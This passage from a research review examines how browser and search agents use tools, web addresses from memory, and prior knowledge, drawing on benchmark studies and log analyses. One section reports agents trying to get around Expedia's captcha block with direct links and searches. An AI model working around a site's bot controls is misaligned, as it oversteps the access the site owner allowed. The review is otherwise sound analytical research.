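| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1% | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 97.3% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6% | 93.7% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0% | 46.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Small models did much worse with all 100 tools, even xLAM, whose developers had trained it specifically to call tools. The four larger models did better with all the tools in 11 of 12 comparisons, counting the medium questions that the table leaves out. A plausible reason is that the shorter list held only the tools needed for one particular solution, so a model that thought of a different solution might have lacked the tools for it.

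The selection of questions exaggerates the benefit of having all the tools for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B. The team used only questions that at least one of these models had already solved with all the tools and a Python solution as a hint. But gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, which were not used to select the questions, also did better with all the tools in five of six comparisons.

A browser usually adds far fewer than 100 actions, so their descriptions alone are unlikely to hurt a large model much. Page contents are more likely to hurt it because they pile up during a run. But the browser that Kim and colleagues added made the input much longer without lowering the WideSearch score.

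Lou and colleagues also found evidence against crowding. They rewrote GPT-4o's tools as plain-language advice, which GPT-5 could read but not run. The advice still took up space in the input, but GPT-5 scored higher with it than with the tools or with neither. This suggests that the harm came from running the tools rather than reading about them. The much weaker GPT-5-nano did not benefit from the advice in the same way.

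### The overhead of the calling format

Each tool call interrupts the model's reasoning and has to follow a strict format. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this hurts performance, an effect they call the "tool-use tax". They added distracting sentences to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and to HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several texts. The arithmetic agent had a calculator, and the HotpotQA agent had tools for searching and reading the supplied text.

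The team compared four conditions, each adding one component. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini.

| Condition | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no tools | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Prompt in the tool-calling style, no tools | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Tools that return a dummy reply | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| Working tools | 76.6% | 86.4% |

The differences between successive rows add up to the total effect of the tools:

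$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{style}} + \Delta_{\text{protocol}} + \Delta_{\text{tool}}$$

For GSM8K, this is $-14.1 = -4.0 - 37.9 + 27.8$. By this account, the calling procedure lowered the model's score by 38 points, and the calculator raised it by only 28. Two Qwen3 models also lost more than they gained, with total losses of 33 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

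The 38-point drop is hard to attribute entirely to the format, because the calculator returned dummy replies and some of the drop must come from models that relied on them. Restoring the working calculator reverses that part of the drop, which then counts as a gain from the tool, so the estimates of the drop and the gain are probably both too large. The total loss of 14 points doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing working tools with no tools.

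Another condition gives better evidence that the calling procedure itself does harm. The researchers rigged the calculator to return the correct answer to the whole problem, whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1 mini still scored lower with this calculator (82.2%) than with no tools (90.7%). But the Qwen3 models scored slightly higher with it than without tools.

With the working calculator, models most often failed by stopping before they had made enough successful calls to finish the calculation. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a small classifier that runs when a model is about to answer and, if necessary, makes it continue. On a held-out set of arithmetic problems, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 50.6% to 69.1%, but it helped the larger models much less.

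The calculator also added little to what the model could do by itself. GPT-4.1 mini got 780 problems right with the working calculator and wrong with the dummy one, but it could solve 744 of these with no tools.

Looking things up is different, because the model often doesn't know the answer. On HotpotQA, which is closer to a lookup task, the total loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points. Search agents also have to call tools, so this overhead can explain a gap between search agents and browser agents only if a browser needs more calls or more complicated ones. A browser often does need more calls, but such a small loss on HotpotQA gives little reason to think they explain a large gap. None of the three models was among the most capable in 2026, and newer ones have had much more training in calling tools.

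### One tool displacing another

*Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent's calls to one tool can displace calls to another. It tests the search agent of the same name, which Kim and colleagues used in their comparison. The agent has one tool for finding words in its saved pages and another for reading a passage. The team removed one capability at a time and ran the agent on 200 BrowseComp questions with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table gives the average number of calls per question.

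| Tools | Correct | Web searches | Word searches in saved pages | Passages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 44.5% | 58.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| No word search | 37.0% | 65.8 | – | 6.7 |
| No passage reading | 39.5% | 64.4 | 6.6 | – |
| Word search in one page at a time | 39.5% | 66.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The model and the search engine stayed the same, so the changes in behaviour come from the change in tools. Without word search, the agent read nearly twice as many passages and made more web searches. When it could no longer search all its saved pages at once, it mostly went back to the web, making about eight more searches per question. The table therefore shows that the agent searches the web less when it has a better way to use saved pages.

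In this experiment, the displacement helped. With each capability, the model made fewer web searches and was more accurate than without it. The same happened on a larger scale with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model. It made 101 web searches per question when it could see only search snippets and 67 when it had the full set of page tools, while its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.5%. Displacement is therefore harmful only if the lost calls were more useful than their replacements.

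The accuracy figures are less certain than the shift in calls. A five-point gap is ten questions, and Liu and colleagues report the best of three runs for each version. In the last row of the table, the agent also wasted some effort attempting searches across all pages, which the scaffold blocked.

In a comparison close to the original puzzle, Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that could open a page and find words in it, but forgot the page when it opened another. It scored 42.0%, slightly more than the 39.5% of the agent that kept every page but could search only one at a time. With a larger Qwen model, the scores were 50.5% and 45.5%. With this restriction, keeping the pages seems to have mostly added bookkeeping instead of giving the agent the advantage it should have.

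The explanation from memory is also a claim about displacement, that the model opens addresses it remembers instead of running more valuable searches. Liu and colleagues show that a model can readily call one tool in place of another, which makes the claim plausible, but they didn't test whether remembered addresses replace searches.

### What separates helpful additions from harmful ones

Agents can also waste many calls on a poor tool without losing much. *Eta Given Delta* (Iskandar and Gamez, 2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25 tasks that involve finding and fixing software faults. The agents could consult system logs, a team's chat messages and its issue tracker. The researchers predicted that only the logs would be useful.

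| Sources available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and issue tracker | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

With all the tools available, GPT-5.3-Codex called the chat tool 49 times, and a judge model rated 42 of those calls unhelpful. But it solved only one more task when the chat and the issue tracker were removed, which could easily be chance. When the logs were removed as well, the two models together solved seven fewer tasks, though this is still a small sample.

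The unhelpful tools did little harm here, probably because they displaced few calls to the logs. GPT-5.3-Codex consulted the logs 79 times when all three sources were available and 87 times when it had only the logs. It also wasted calls on the chat, which could have done more harm under a tighter limit on steps.

The formula $q(n - s)$ fits these results fairly well. A new tool helps when, on the tasks where the agent uses it, it does better than what the agent would have done otherwise. The logs contained information that the agent could not get elsewhere, and the interfaces written by people were more reliable than clicking through pages. The calculator mostly did sums that GPT-4.1 mini could do without it. GPT-4o's web tools were worse than GPT-5's own clicking but better than GPT-5-nano's, so they hurt GPT-5 and helped GPT-5-nano.

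*InData* found that stronger models cope better with long lists of tools. But their own methods also work better, so handing a task to a mediocre tool can lower their performance more. A new model can therefore do worse than an older one when both are given the same extra tool, even if the new model is better at choosing tools.

Mistakes also do less harm when they are obvious and easy to undo. In *InData*, a bad call usually produced an error message and used up one turn, after which the model could try something else. By contrast, one of GPT-4o's web tools could carry out a whole series of clicks on the wrong page before the agent regained control.

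By these standards, a browser is worth adding for tasks that require operating a page, but it is riskier for plain lookups, where search already works fairly well. Direct navigation is riskier still, because some of its failures are hard to notice. How much direct navigation lowers an agent's score depends heavily on $q$, the share of tasks on which agents open an address from memory.

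## Do browser agents go to remembered addresses instead of searching?

When a task names a website, agents often write addresses for it themselves. On general questions, they nearly always searched in the one direct test so far. No published study has shown that remembered addresses lower a browser agent's score. In the closest thing to an experiment, removing most guessed addresses saved effort but barely changed accuracy.

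### What would count as evidence

The hypothesis combines three claims: the agent opens an address that was not in its input, it does this instead of searching, and its answer is worse than the one a search would have produced.

A trajectory can establish the first claim only if it includes the agent's instructions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, prints part of a run in WebArena's simulated shop. The agent tries to open homepage.com, gets an error page and tries again. It was probably doing as instructed while the server was down, because WebArena's standard instructions tell agents that homepage.com lists the sites they can visit. A reader who hadn't seen those instructions could think the agent had invented the address.

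The other two claims need a comparison, because a trajectory shows only the route the agent took. Researchers could stop a run just before the agent opens a remembered address, restart it from that point with a search, and compare the results over many tasks. They could also run the same browser agent twice and, the second time, let it open only addresses it had already seen. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

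Direct navigation would also have to be very common to explain the largest gaps. GPT-5's completion rate on *VeriWeb* was 14.6% with a browser and 32.5% with search. Even if every run with direct navigation scored zero, GPT-5 would have had to navigate directly on about 55% of tasks to produce that drop, assuming those tasks were typical of the benchmark. *VeriWeb* doesn't report how often agents navigated directly. Retrieval failures were rarely the majority of errors for any design, but the failure labels don't distinguish dead addresses from other causes.

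### A direct test on trivia questions

While studying what users disliked about browser agents, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in *BrowserArena* that agents sometimes navigated directly to a website they treated as essential to the task. This could slow them down if the site was harder to use than those a Google search would have returned.

To see how common this was, the team ran five models in Browser Use on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a collection written by trivia enthusiasts, and sorted the 500 trajectories by hand.

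| Model | Used the Google search action | Searched on google.com | Opened Wikipedia directly | Answered directly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

Of the 438 runs that did not fail, 428 used Google and one went straight to Wikipedia. Llama 4 often opened google.com from memory, but it did so to search. Being able to open any address did not make these models stop searching.

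The instructions weaken this result because they steered the agents towards Google. Anupam and colleagues describe the agents as tending to "follow the instruction" and use Google as their main source, so the test partly measures obedience. Browser Use also offered Google search as a single action, which made searching as easy as opening an address.

The questions were also poorly suited to direct navigation. A trivia question typically describes a person or thing and asks for its name. The obvious Wikipedia page is the one about the answer, so a model that knows which page to open already knows the answer. A question about a ministry's 2019 annual report is different because it identifies the source but not the answer. Trivia is also easy enough that a model may not need any particular page, and o4-mini answered nine questions without looking anything up.

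On the other hand, Wikipedia addresses are among the easiest to recall. If models opened remembered pages whenever they could, they should have done so more than once in 438 runs. The test is fairly good evidence against a general habit, at least in these early 2025 models, but weak evidence about tasks that point to a particular site. It also didn't compare how accurate the models were with each route, so it can't show whether direct navigation does harm.

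### When the task names a website

The same five models wrote addresses much more readily in another of the team's tests. It had 220 tasks that asked for something "on Expedia", a travel site that reliably blocked the agents with a captcha. A model judge listed the ways each agent tried to get around the block. These included opening a likely address on the site without searching for it and looking for alternative links through Google.

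| Model | Tried a direct link | Tried a Google search |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 43% |

Direct navigation was common here, but the agents often searched in the same run. o4-mini did both in nearly every run. The agents were also reacting to a blocked page, so these figures are weak evidence of what they would have tried first on a working site.

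Direct navigation was also fairly common on the 109 tasks that users made up themselves. When the team clustered users' comments on the agents' steps, the label "direct URL navigation attempts" applied to 77 of 218 examples, or 35%. The label covers successful attempts as well as failed ones, and users could name the site they wanted, as one did in asking for a train on the ticket site Trainline. The 35% therefore doesn't measure how often remembered addresses caused runs to fail. The team had also asked for tasks that involve using websites, and told users to avoid anything that a page of search results could answer.

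More recent logs show a similar pattern. The company ora, which rates websites on how well agents can use them, reports in *What agents actually reach* (2026) that most visits to homepages and documentation came from the agent's prior knowledge. Agents reached the homepage in about 84% of runs, almost always on the first turn, and searched the web in only about 38%. When they did search, they mostly looked for an address and then took the answer from the site itself.

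These tasks are about particular companies and their products, so going to the company's website first is usually sensible. The agents' guesses were less reliable for pages below the homepage. Agents tried the address ending in "/api" in about 11% of runs and found a page there in about 2% of runs, so about one guess in five or six worked.

In one of ora's published logs, an agent guessed two wrong addresses but still answered the question. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, what agent-browser.dev does and who it is for. The agent was running the small model Haiku 4.5. The homepage returned almost no text. The agent then tried "/docs" and "/pricing", and both returned errors. It searched the web, found the project's description on the code-hosting site GitHub, and gave a full explanation. ora recorded that the run took 48 seconds and that prior knowledge accounted for only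 10% of the pages the agent tried to fetch.

A second log fits the hypothesis more closely. In it, the same agent and model answered the same question about rajeevg.com only partially. According to ora, 78% of the fetches came from prior knowledge, 11% from web search and 11% from pages the agent had already opened. The agent tried addresses including "/features", "/posts" and "/tools".

This run had a large share of remembered or guessed addresses and a poor result, but the guesses probably didn't cause the result. The agent also searched 11 times and still did poorly. According to the log, the problem was the site, whose text appears only after JavaScript runs, so an agent with a full browser might well have done better.

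### What happens when the guesses stop

The best evidence of harm comes from Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation. Aadit Shah, an engineer there, describes how Claude Code kept landing on missing pages in that documentation. Mintlify had reduced pages to plain marked-up text to make them easier for agents to read. This also removed the navigation menus, so agents had no links to follow and made up addresses instead.

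Mintlify fixed this by ending each page with a link to llms.txt, a file that lists every page on the site. It then compared four versions of the same documentation: ordinary web pages, plain text, plain text with the link, and plain text with the entire list pasted into every page. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex each answered five questions on each of 20 sites, three times per version, for 2,400 runs. A program between the agents and the sites recorded every address the agents requested.

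Adding the link cut the number of dead addresses by about 90% and saved many fetches and tokens. Accuracy hardly changed and was in the mid-to-high 90s with all four versions. The agents eventually found the right page with every version. In later runs with three more models, the link also eliminated nearly all the dead addresses.

| Model | Dead addresses per task, without the link | With the link |
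|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 6.79 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.11 | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.13 | 0.00 |

This comes close to a causal test, because the company changed how much the agents guessed but kept the models and questions the same. It suggests that even six or seven dead addresses per task don't necessarily lower accuracy if the agent can keep trying.

The result may not carry over to harder tasks. Accuracy was in the 90s, which left little room for improvement, and wasted fetches would matter more in a difficult research task with a limit on steps. The guesses also failed with an error, which is easy to notice. Agents made many of the addresses by adding ".md", the usual ending for such text files, to the address of a page they had seen, which is different from recalling an address from training. Mintlify also has a commercial interest in showing that llms.txt works, although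 it has published the benchmark's code and data.

GPT-5.6 tried six times as many dead addresses as Claude Fable 5 on the same sites. If direct navigation lowers scores on harder tasks, it could lower some models' scores much more than others', which is the pattern *VeriWeb* found for GPT-5 and o3. But nobody has counted dead addresses for those two models on that benchmark.

### Too much searching, and search boxes that don't exist

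Browser agents can also fail by relying on search too much. In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated tasks that require combining facts from two or more web pages. They ran two browser agents, Browser Use and AgentOccam, on GPT-4o and examined 100 failures. In 90 of them, the agent never reached all the pages it needed, often because it misread links or went in loops. It stopped too early in 40 and relied too heavily on the website's own search box in 40. Some failures are counted in more than one of these groups.

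The agents used sites' search boxes when following links would have taken them to the right page, and their poor queries returned irrelevant or overly broad results. This behavior is almost the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But a site's search box covers only that site and is often much worse than Google, so the finding doesn't show that the agents used web search enough. The analysis also has no category for invented addresses, which could have been involved in some of the 90 failures to reach a page.

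Agents sometimes try to use a search box that isn't on the page. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied how the small model Qwen2.5-7B acts on live websites. At each step, the program gave the model a list of every action available on the page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions the model chose were not on the list.

Most often, the agent tried to use a control with a name like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". When it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer, it tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The page had no such box, and the agent should have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

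The team could partly predict these mistakes from the model's internal activity before it began its reply. Given one invented and one valid action, a simple classifier ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Adjusting the model's activity along the direction the classifier found corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The adjustment lost much of its effect after a minor change to how the prompt listed the actions, so it probably didn't target a general cause of the mistakes.

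This resembles direct navigation in that the model acts on what it expects a website to have instead of what it has been shown. But the model could only click, scroll, type and hover, so it couldn't open an address directly. Its most common mistake was also trying to search. At most, the study makes it more plausible that a model would guess an address, but it isn't evidence that the model would do so instead of searching.

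### How reliable are remembered addresses?

Nobody has measured how often agents reach the right page when they open an address from memory, but there are large measurements of a related behaviour, the links that models cite in their answers. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

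| System | Links that did not work | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The ten models invented 3% to 13% of their links, and 5% to 18% of links did not work. In a second set of 168,021 links from three other models, the share that did not work varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

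Most of these links probably did not come from memory, so they don't show that a remembered address works at least 80% of the time. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of four chat platforms, including the search results the models had received. About 5% of the links cited by ChatGPT and Claude did not appear in those results, compared with under 1% for Grok and none for DeepSeek. Even these few links may not all have come from memory, since a model can also get an address from the user or from a page it has read.

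Amani and colleagues used the same method and classified 1% to 2% of citations as invented links. Some of these links came from the search results. A search engine is unlikely to invent an address, so those pages probably existed and the archive never saved them. Rao and colleagues describe their own figures as lower bounds, partly because they left out links that block automated visitors. But gaps in the archive inflate the figures by making some stale links look invented.

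Error rates for cited links are also hard to apply to the links an agent opens. A model usually cites a page to support something it has already written, while an agent opens a page to find out something it doesn't know. An agent that opens a dead address gets an error and can try another, so the failed address may never appear in its answer. Citation error rates therefore leave out many of the failures that matter most here. They can also leave out pages that load but don't help, since a link that redirects to a site's home page counts as working.

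Research on how models recall academic references gives a better idea of which addresses they are likely to remember. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without tools, for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

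The model recalled frequently cited papers much more accurately. Niimi used citation counts as a rough measure of how often a reference had appeared in the training data. Accuracy started to rise at around 90 citations and levelled off near 1,200, above which the model reproduced references almost word for word. The model recalled titles and first authors most easily. It needed far more repetition to learn journal names and numbers, and had hardly learned publication years.

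Web addresses probably follow a similar pattern, although this is an inference from a small study of one model. The name of a well-known organisation's website appears many times in the training data, while the address of one report on that site may appear only a few times and often contains a year or a file number. An address with one wrong character usually doesn't work, whereas a reader can still find a paper from a reference with the wrong page numbers.

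This fits with how well models recall Wikipedia's title-based addresses. *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, which introduced LLM-URL, also found that the first page retrieved was useful significantly more often when a model was asked for Wikipedia addresses than when it was asked for titles alone.

Some web addresses contain filters, such as a price limit or a date range, that a model has to write for each task. Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, describe made-up filters as the main way their browser agent's navigation action fails. But they also report a case where a single constructed address replaced a dozen clicks, so preventing an agent from writing its own addresses would remove a useful shortcut along with these failures.

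### When does guessing first pay?

In the earlier example with 100 lookup tasks, an agent that guessed first did better than one that only searched, as long as it noticed enough of its failed guesses and then searched. The same reasoning gives a general rule for when to guess first. The rule is an illustration, and the numbers below are not measurements. Let $p$ be the chance that the remembered address gives the answer, $q$ the chance that a search does, and $d$ the chance that, after a wrong guess, the agent notices and searches.

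An agent that searches first succeeds with probability $q$. One that guesses first succeeds either through the guess or, after a miss that it notices, through the search:

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,q.$$

Guessing first wins when this is greater than $q$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(1 - dq) > q(1-d)$, and so

$$p > \frac{q(1-d)}{1-dq}.$$

The table shows how often the guess has to be right for the two strategies to break even.

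| Success rate of search ($q$) | Never notices a miss ($d = 0$) | Notices half ($d = 0.5$) | Notices 90% ($d = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

If search works 70% of the time, an agent that notices half its wrong guesses ($d = 0.5$) must guess the address correctly more than 54% of the time to do better than searching. If it notices 90%, the threshold falls to 19%. The agent's ability to recognise a bad page can therefore matter more than the quality of its memory. Missing pages that return an error raise $d$, while old pages with plausible but outdated figures lower it. $d$ also falls when agents see an error but don't change course.

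The calculation favors guessing because it assumes that a wrong guess doesn't hurt the search that follows. If the guess uses up steps or fills the context, that search might work only 60% of the time instead of 70%. An agent that notices 90% of its wrong guesses would then need to guess correctly about 35% of the time, up from 19%.

It also gives the agent that guesses a second chance but gives none to the agent that searches. If the searching agent also notices its failures with probability $d$, and then tries the remembered address, it succeeds with probability $q + (1-q)\,d\,p$. Subtracting this from the success rate of guessing first leaves

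$$(p - q)(1 - d).$$

As long as the agent misses some of its mistakes, guessing first is now better only if $p$ is greater than $q$, no matter how many mistakes it catches. The low thresholds in the table therefore apply only to an agent that would give up after a failed search, and most search agents can at least try another query.

The calculation leaves out speed, the main attraction of a good guess. A correct address takes one step, while a search takes at least two if the agent has to open a result. Guessing first makes sense for the homepage of a well-known company, where $p$ is close to 1, but $p$ is probably too low to justify it for a report deep inside a ministry's website.

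## When agents do search, how much does memory still steer them?

A search agent can rely heavily on memory even if it never opens a web address from memory. Its memory may supply the answer before the first query, or a guess that the agent then searches for by name. Agents seem to do this often on older benchmarks, but it is less clear how often it lowers their performance.

The most detailed evidence comes from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which tested recent models on BrowseComp, first without tools and then with a search tool but with every document known to support the answer deleted. It also traced where the models' queries came from. The paper concludes that agents tend to form answers from memory and use search mainly to confirm them, a habit it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence.

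### Answering with no tools

Without tools, six models attempted each question from four benchmarks four times. Pass@4, the share of questions a model got right at least once, averaged 38.9% across all models and benchmarks. On BrowseComp, it ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart.

Pass@4 can overstate how much a model knows, because a model that is guessing gets four attempts at each question. If it has probability $p$ of answering correctly on each attempt, it gets the question right at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. MiniMax M2.5 could therefore score 44.5% while being right on only 14% of single attempts, if every question is equally hard for it. It could also get that score by always answering 44.5% of the questions correctly and never the rest. Its single-attempt accuracy is probably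 between 14% and 44.5%.

The conditions also varied. The team switched off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step-by-step reasoning for this test, so that model may know more than its score suggests.

With one attempt per question, older models mostly scored much lower. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 26.2% of a subset of BrowseComp without retrieval and o3 answered 19.5%. None of the other eight models they tested got above 7.5%. They suspect that GPT-5 and o3 were trained on BrowseComp itself. This is plausible because BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data, according to Anthropic research cited in *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

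*LiveBrowseComp* argues that leaks don't fully explain closed-book scores, because a model with broad knowledge can work out some answers from the clues. A closed-book score can't distinguish these answers from leaked ones. The difference matters outside the benchmark because leaked answers help only with benchmark questions, while broad knowledge would also steer an agent's searches on a user's own question.

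### What search adds

As a remedy, *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging search agents by the gap between their scores with and without tools. The paper's 30-billion-parameter model, also called REDSearcher, was trained for long searches. Without tools, it scored lowest of the compared systems, while several strong rivals kept a fair share of their accuracy. With tools, it reached 42.1% on BrowseComp and 80.1% on GAIA, where GPT-5 scored 76.7%.

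The team had trained for this pattern by discarding practice questions that a model could answer without tools. It also disguised the page addresses in its simulated web so that REDSearcher would not learn to rely on the format of Wikipedia's addresses.

REDSearcher's low score without tools may only mean that it has memorized fewer facts, so the score doesn't show that it relies less on memory. Small models usually memorize less than large ones, and the large open models in the paper's main comparison have more than ten times as many parameters as REDSearcher.

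The raw gap also penalises models that know a lot. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, search added 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's BrowseComp score and only 28.5 to MiniMax M2.5's. But MiniMax M2.5 had less room to improve. A fairer measure divides the gain by the share of questions the model could not answer before. With $C$ for the closed-book score and $W$ for the score with tools, this is

$$g = \frac{W - C}{1 - C}.$$

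By this measure, search gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62% of the answers it lacked and MiniMax M2.5 51%, a much smaller difference. Even this measure assumes that an agent with search still gives every correct answer it would have given without it.

### A document collection that researchers can edit

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so researchers can remove every document that supports an answer, which nobody can do on the live web.

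Chen, Ma and colleagues built it by giving o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and having the model search for pages that supported each clue. Students then spent over 400 hours checking the clues against the text and marking the "gold" documents, which contain the final answer. Of the original 1,266 questions, 830 remained. The team dropped 137 because it couldn't retrieve one or more of the pages, sometimes because o3 had invented the address.

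The team also added documents to the collection to make searching hard. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team added pages that Google returned for them. Many of these pages, known as hard negatives, match part of a question without answering it. On average, a question has about 6 supporting documents and 76 negatives.

The labels seem reliable, because GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when it was given all the supporting documents, but only 35.4% when it had to find them with a strong search system. The main weakness is that the collection may contain useful documents that nobody labelled.

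### Search with the evidence removed

*LiveBrowseComp* deleted all the supporting and gold documents and let agents search what was left. The table compares pass@4 in this setting with the closed-book score.

| Model | No tools | Search, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
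| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did much worse with this crippled search than with no search. The team argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when it finds no support for it, but that useless documents lead these agents to abandon theirs.

That may be right, but the two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to note uncertainty and "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that followed these instructions would guess when closed-book and hold back when searching, and the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The Kimi models had a different search prompt and their scores fell about as far, so the wording of the default prompt can't explain the whole drop.

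Dropping an unsupported guess can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent thinks its guess has a 40% chance of being right. If the guess is right, a search finds support 80% of the time, and if it is wrong, a search finds apparent support 10% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the guess is right falls to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 0.13.$$

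The agent could not have known that researchers had deleted the evidence. Submitting the guess would still maximise its score, since the scoring didn't penalise wrong answers, but a careful researcher might well say they didn't know.

The deletion also left the hard negatives in place, and these can give a searching model a wrong candidate that fits several clues. A model answering from memory doesn't retrieve them.

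To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often the agents declined to answer and how often they answered wrongly. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) sorted answers this way in a similar experiment. The researchers replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote one document per query and could make it irrelevant, false or untrustworthy when instructed. They ran 12 agents on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

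All 12 agents scored much lower when every document was irrelevant, but for different reasons. Agents running small versions of GPT-5 mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they hit the limit of 100 calls. Search-R1 answered anyway, and its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. A low score in this condition could therefore mean that an agent gave no answer or that it answered without evidence and was wrong.

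Rousseau and colleagues also found that search results don't always override what agents already know. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still got 60% of the HotpotQA questions right, presumably from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy fell almost to zero, but these agents could answer almost none of those questions without tools, so they had little knowledge for the false documents to override.

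### Knowing enough and still answering wrongly

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that searching can make an agent miss answers it would otherwise get. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that give no hint of how to find the answer, such as who the father of the footballer Kane Cornes is. The agent works in a copy of Wikipedia in which the researchers have hidden the direct route. It has to find Kane's brother, then the brother's stepmother, then her husband. Each name appears only on the previous person's page.

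WebDetective accepts memory as a legitimate source of facts. If an agent skips a page, WebDetective separately tests whether the model can supply the missing fact, and counts it as known if so. It then compares whether the agent had every fact it needed, from search or memory, with whether the agent answered correctly.

They distinguish two ways a model can fail despite having enough knowledge. It "forgets" when it can state a fact in isolation but doesn't use it during the task. It is "led astray" when it could answer from the relevant evidence alone but fails when that evidence is mixed with everything else it has read. The last two columns below are shares of the questions on which the model had enough knowledge.

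| Model | Had enough knowledge | Correct | Forgot | Led astray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 17.7% | 32.9% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | 21.5% | 63.5% | 19.3% |

Across all the models tested, forgetting was about ten points more common than being led astray, and Song, Liu and colleagues call it the main bottleneck. But very high rates of forgetting among some weaker models raise that average. In each of the five highest-scoring models, being led astray was at least as common as forgetting. This fits the view in *LiveBrowseComp* that clutter from a search can keep an agent from giving an answer it was able to give.

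However, the measure of knowledge is imperfect. The open model gpt-oss-120b answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, though it counted as having enough knowledge on only 16.0% of them.

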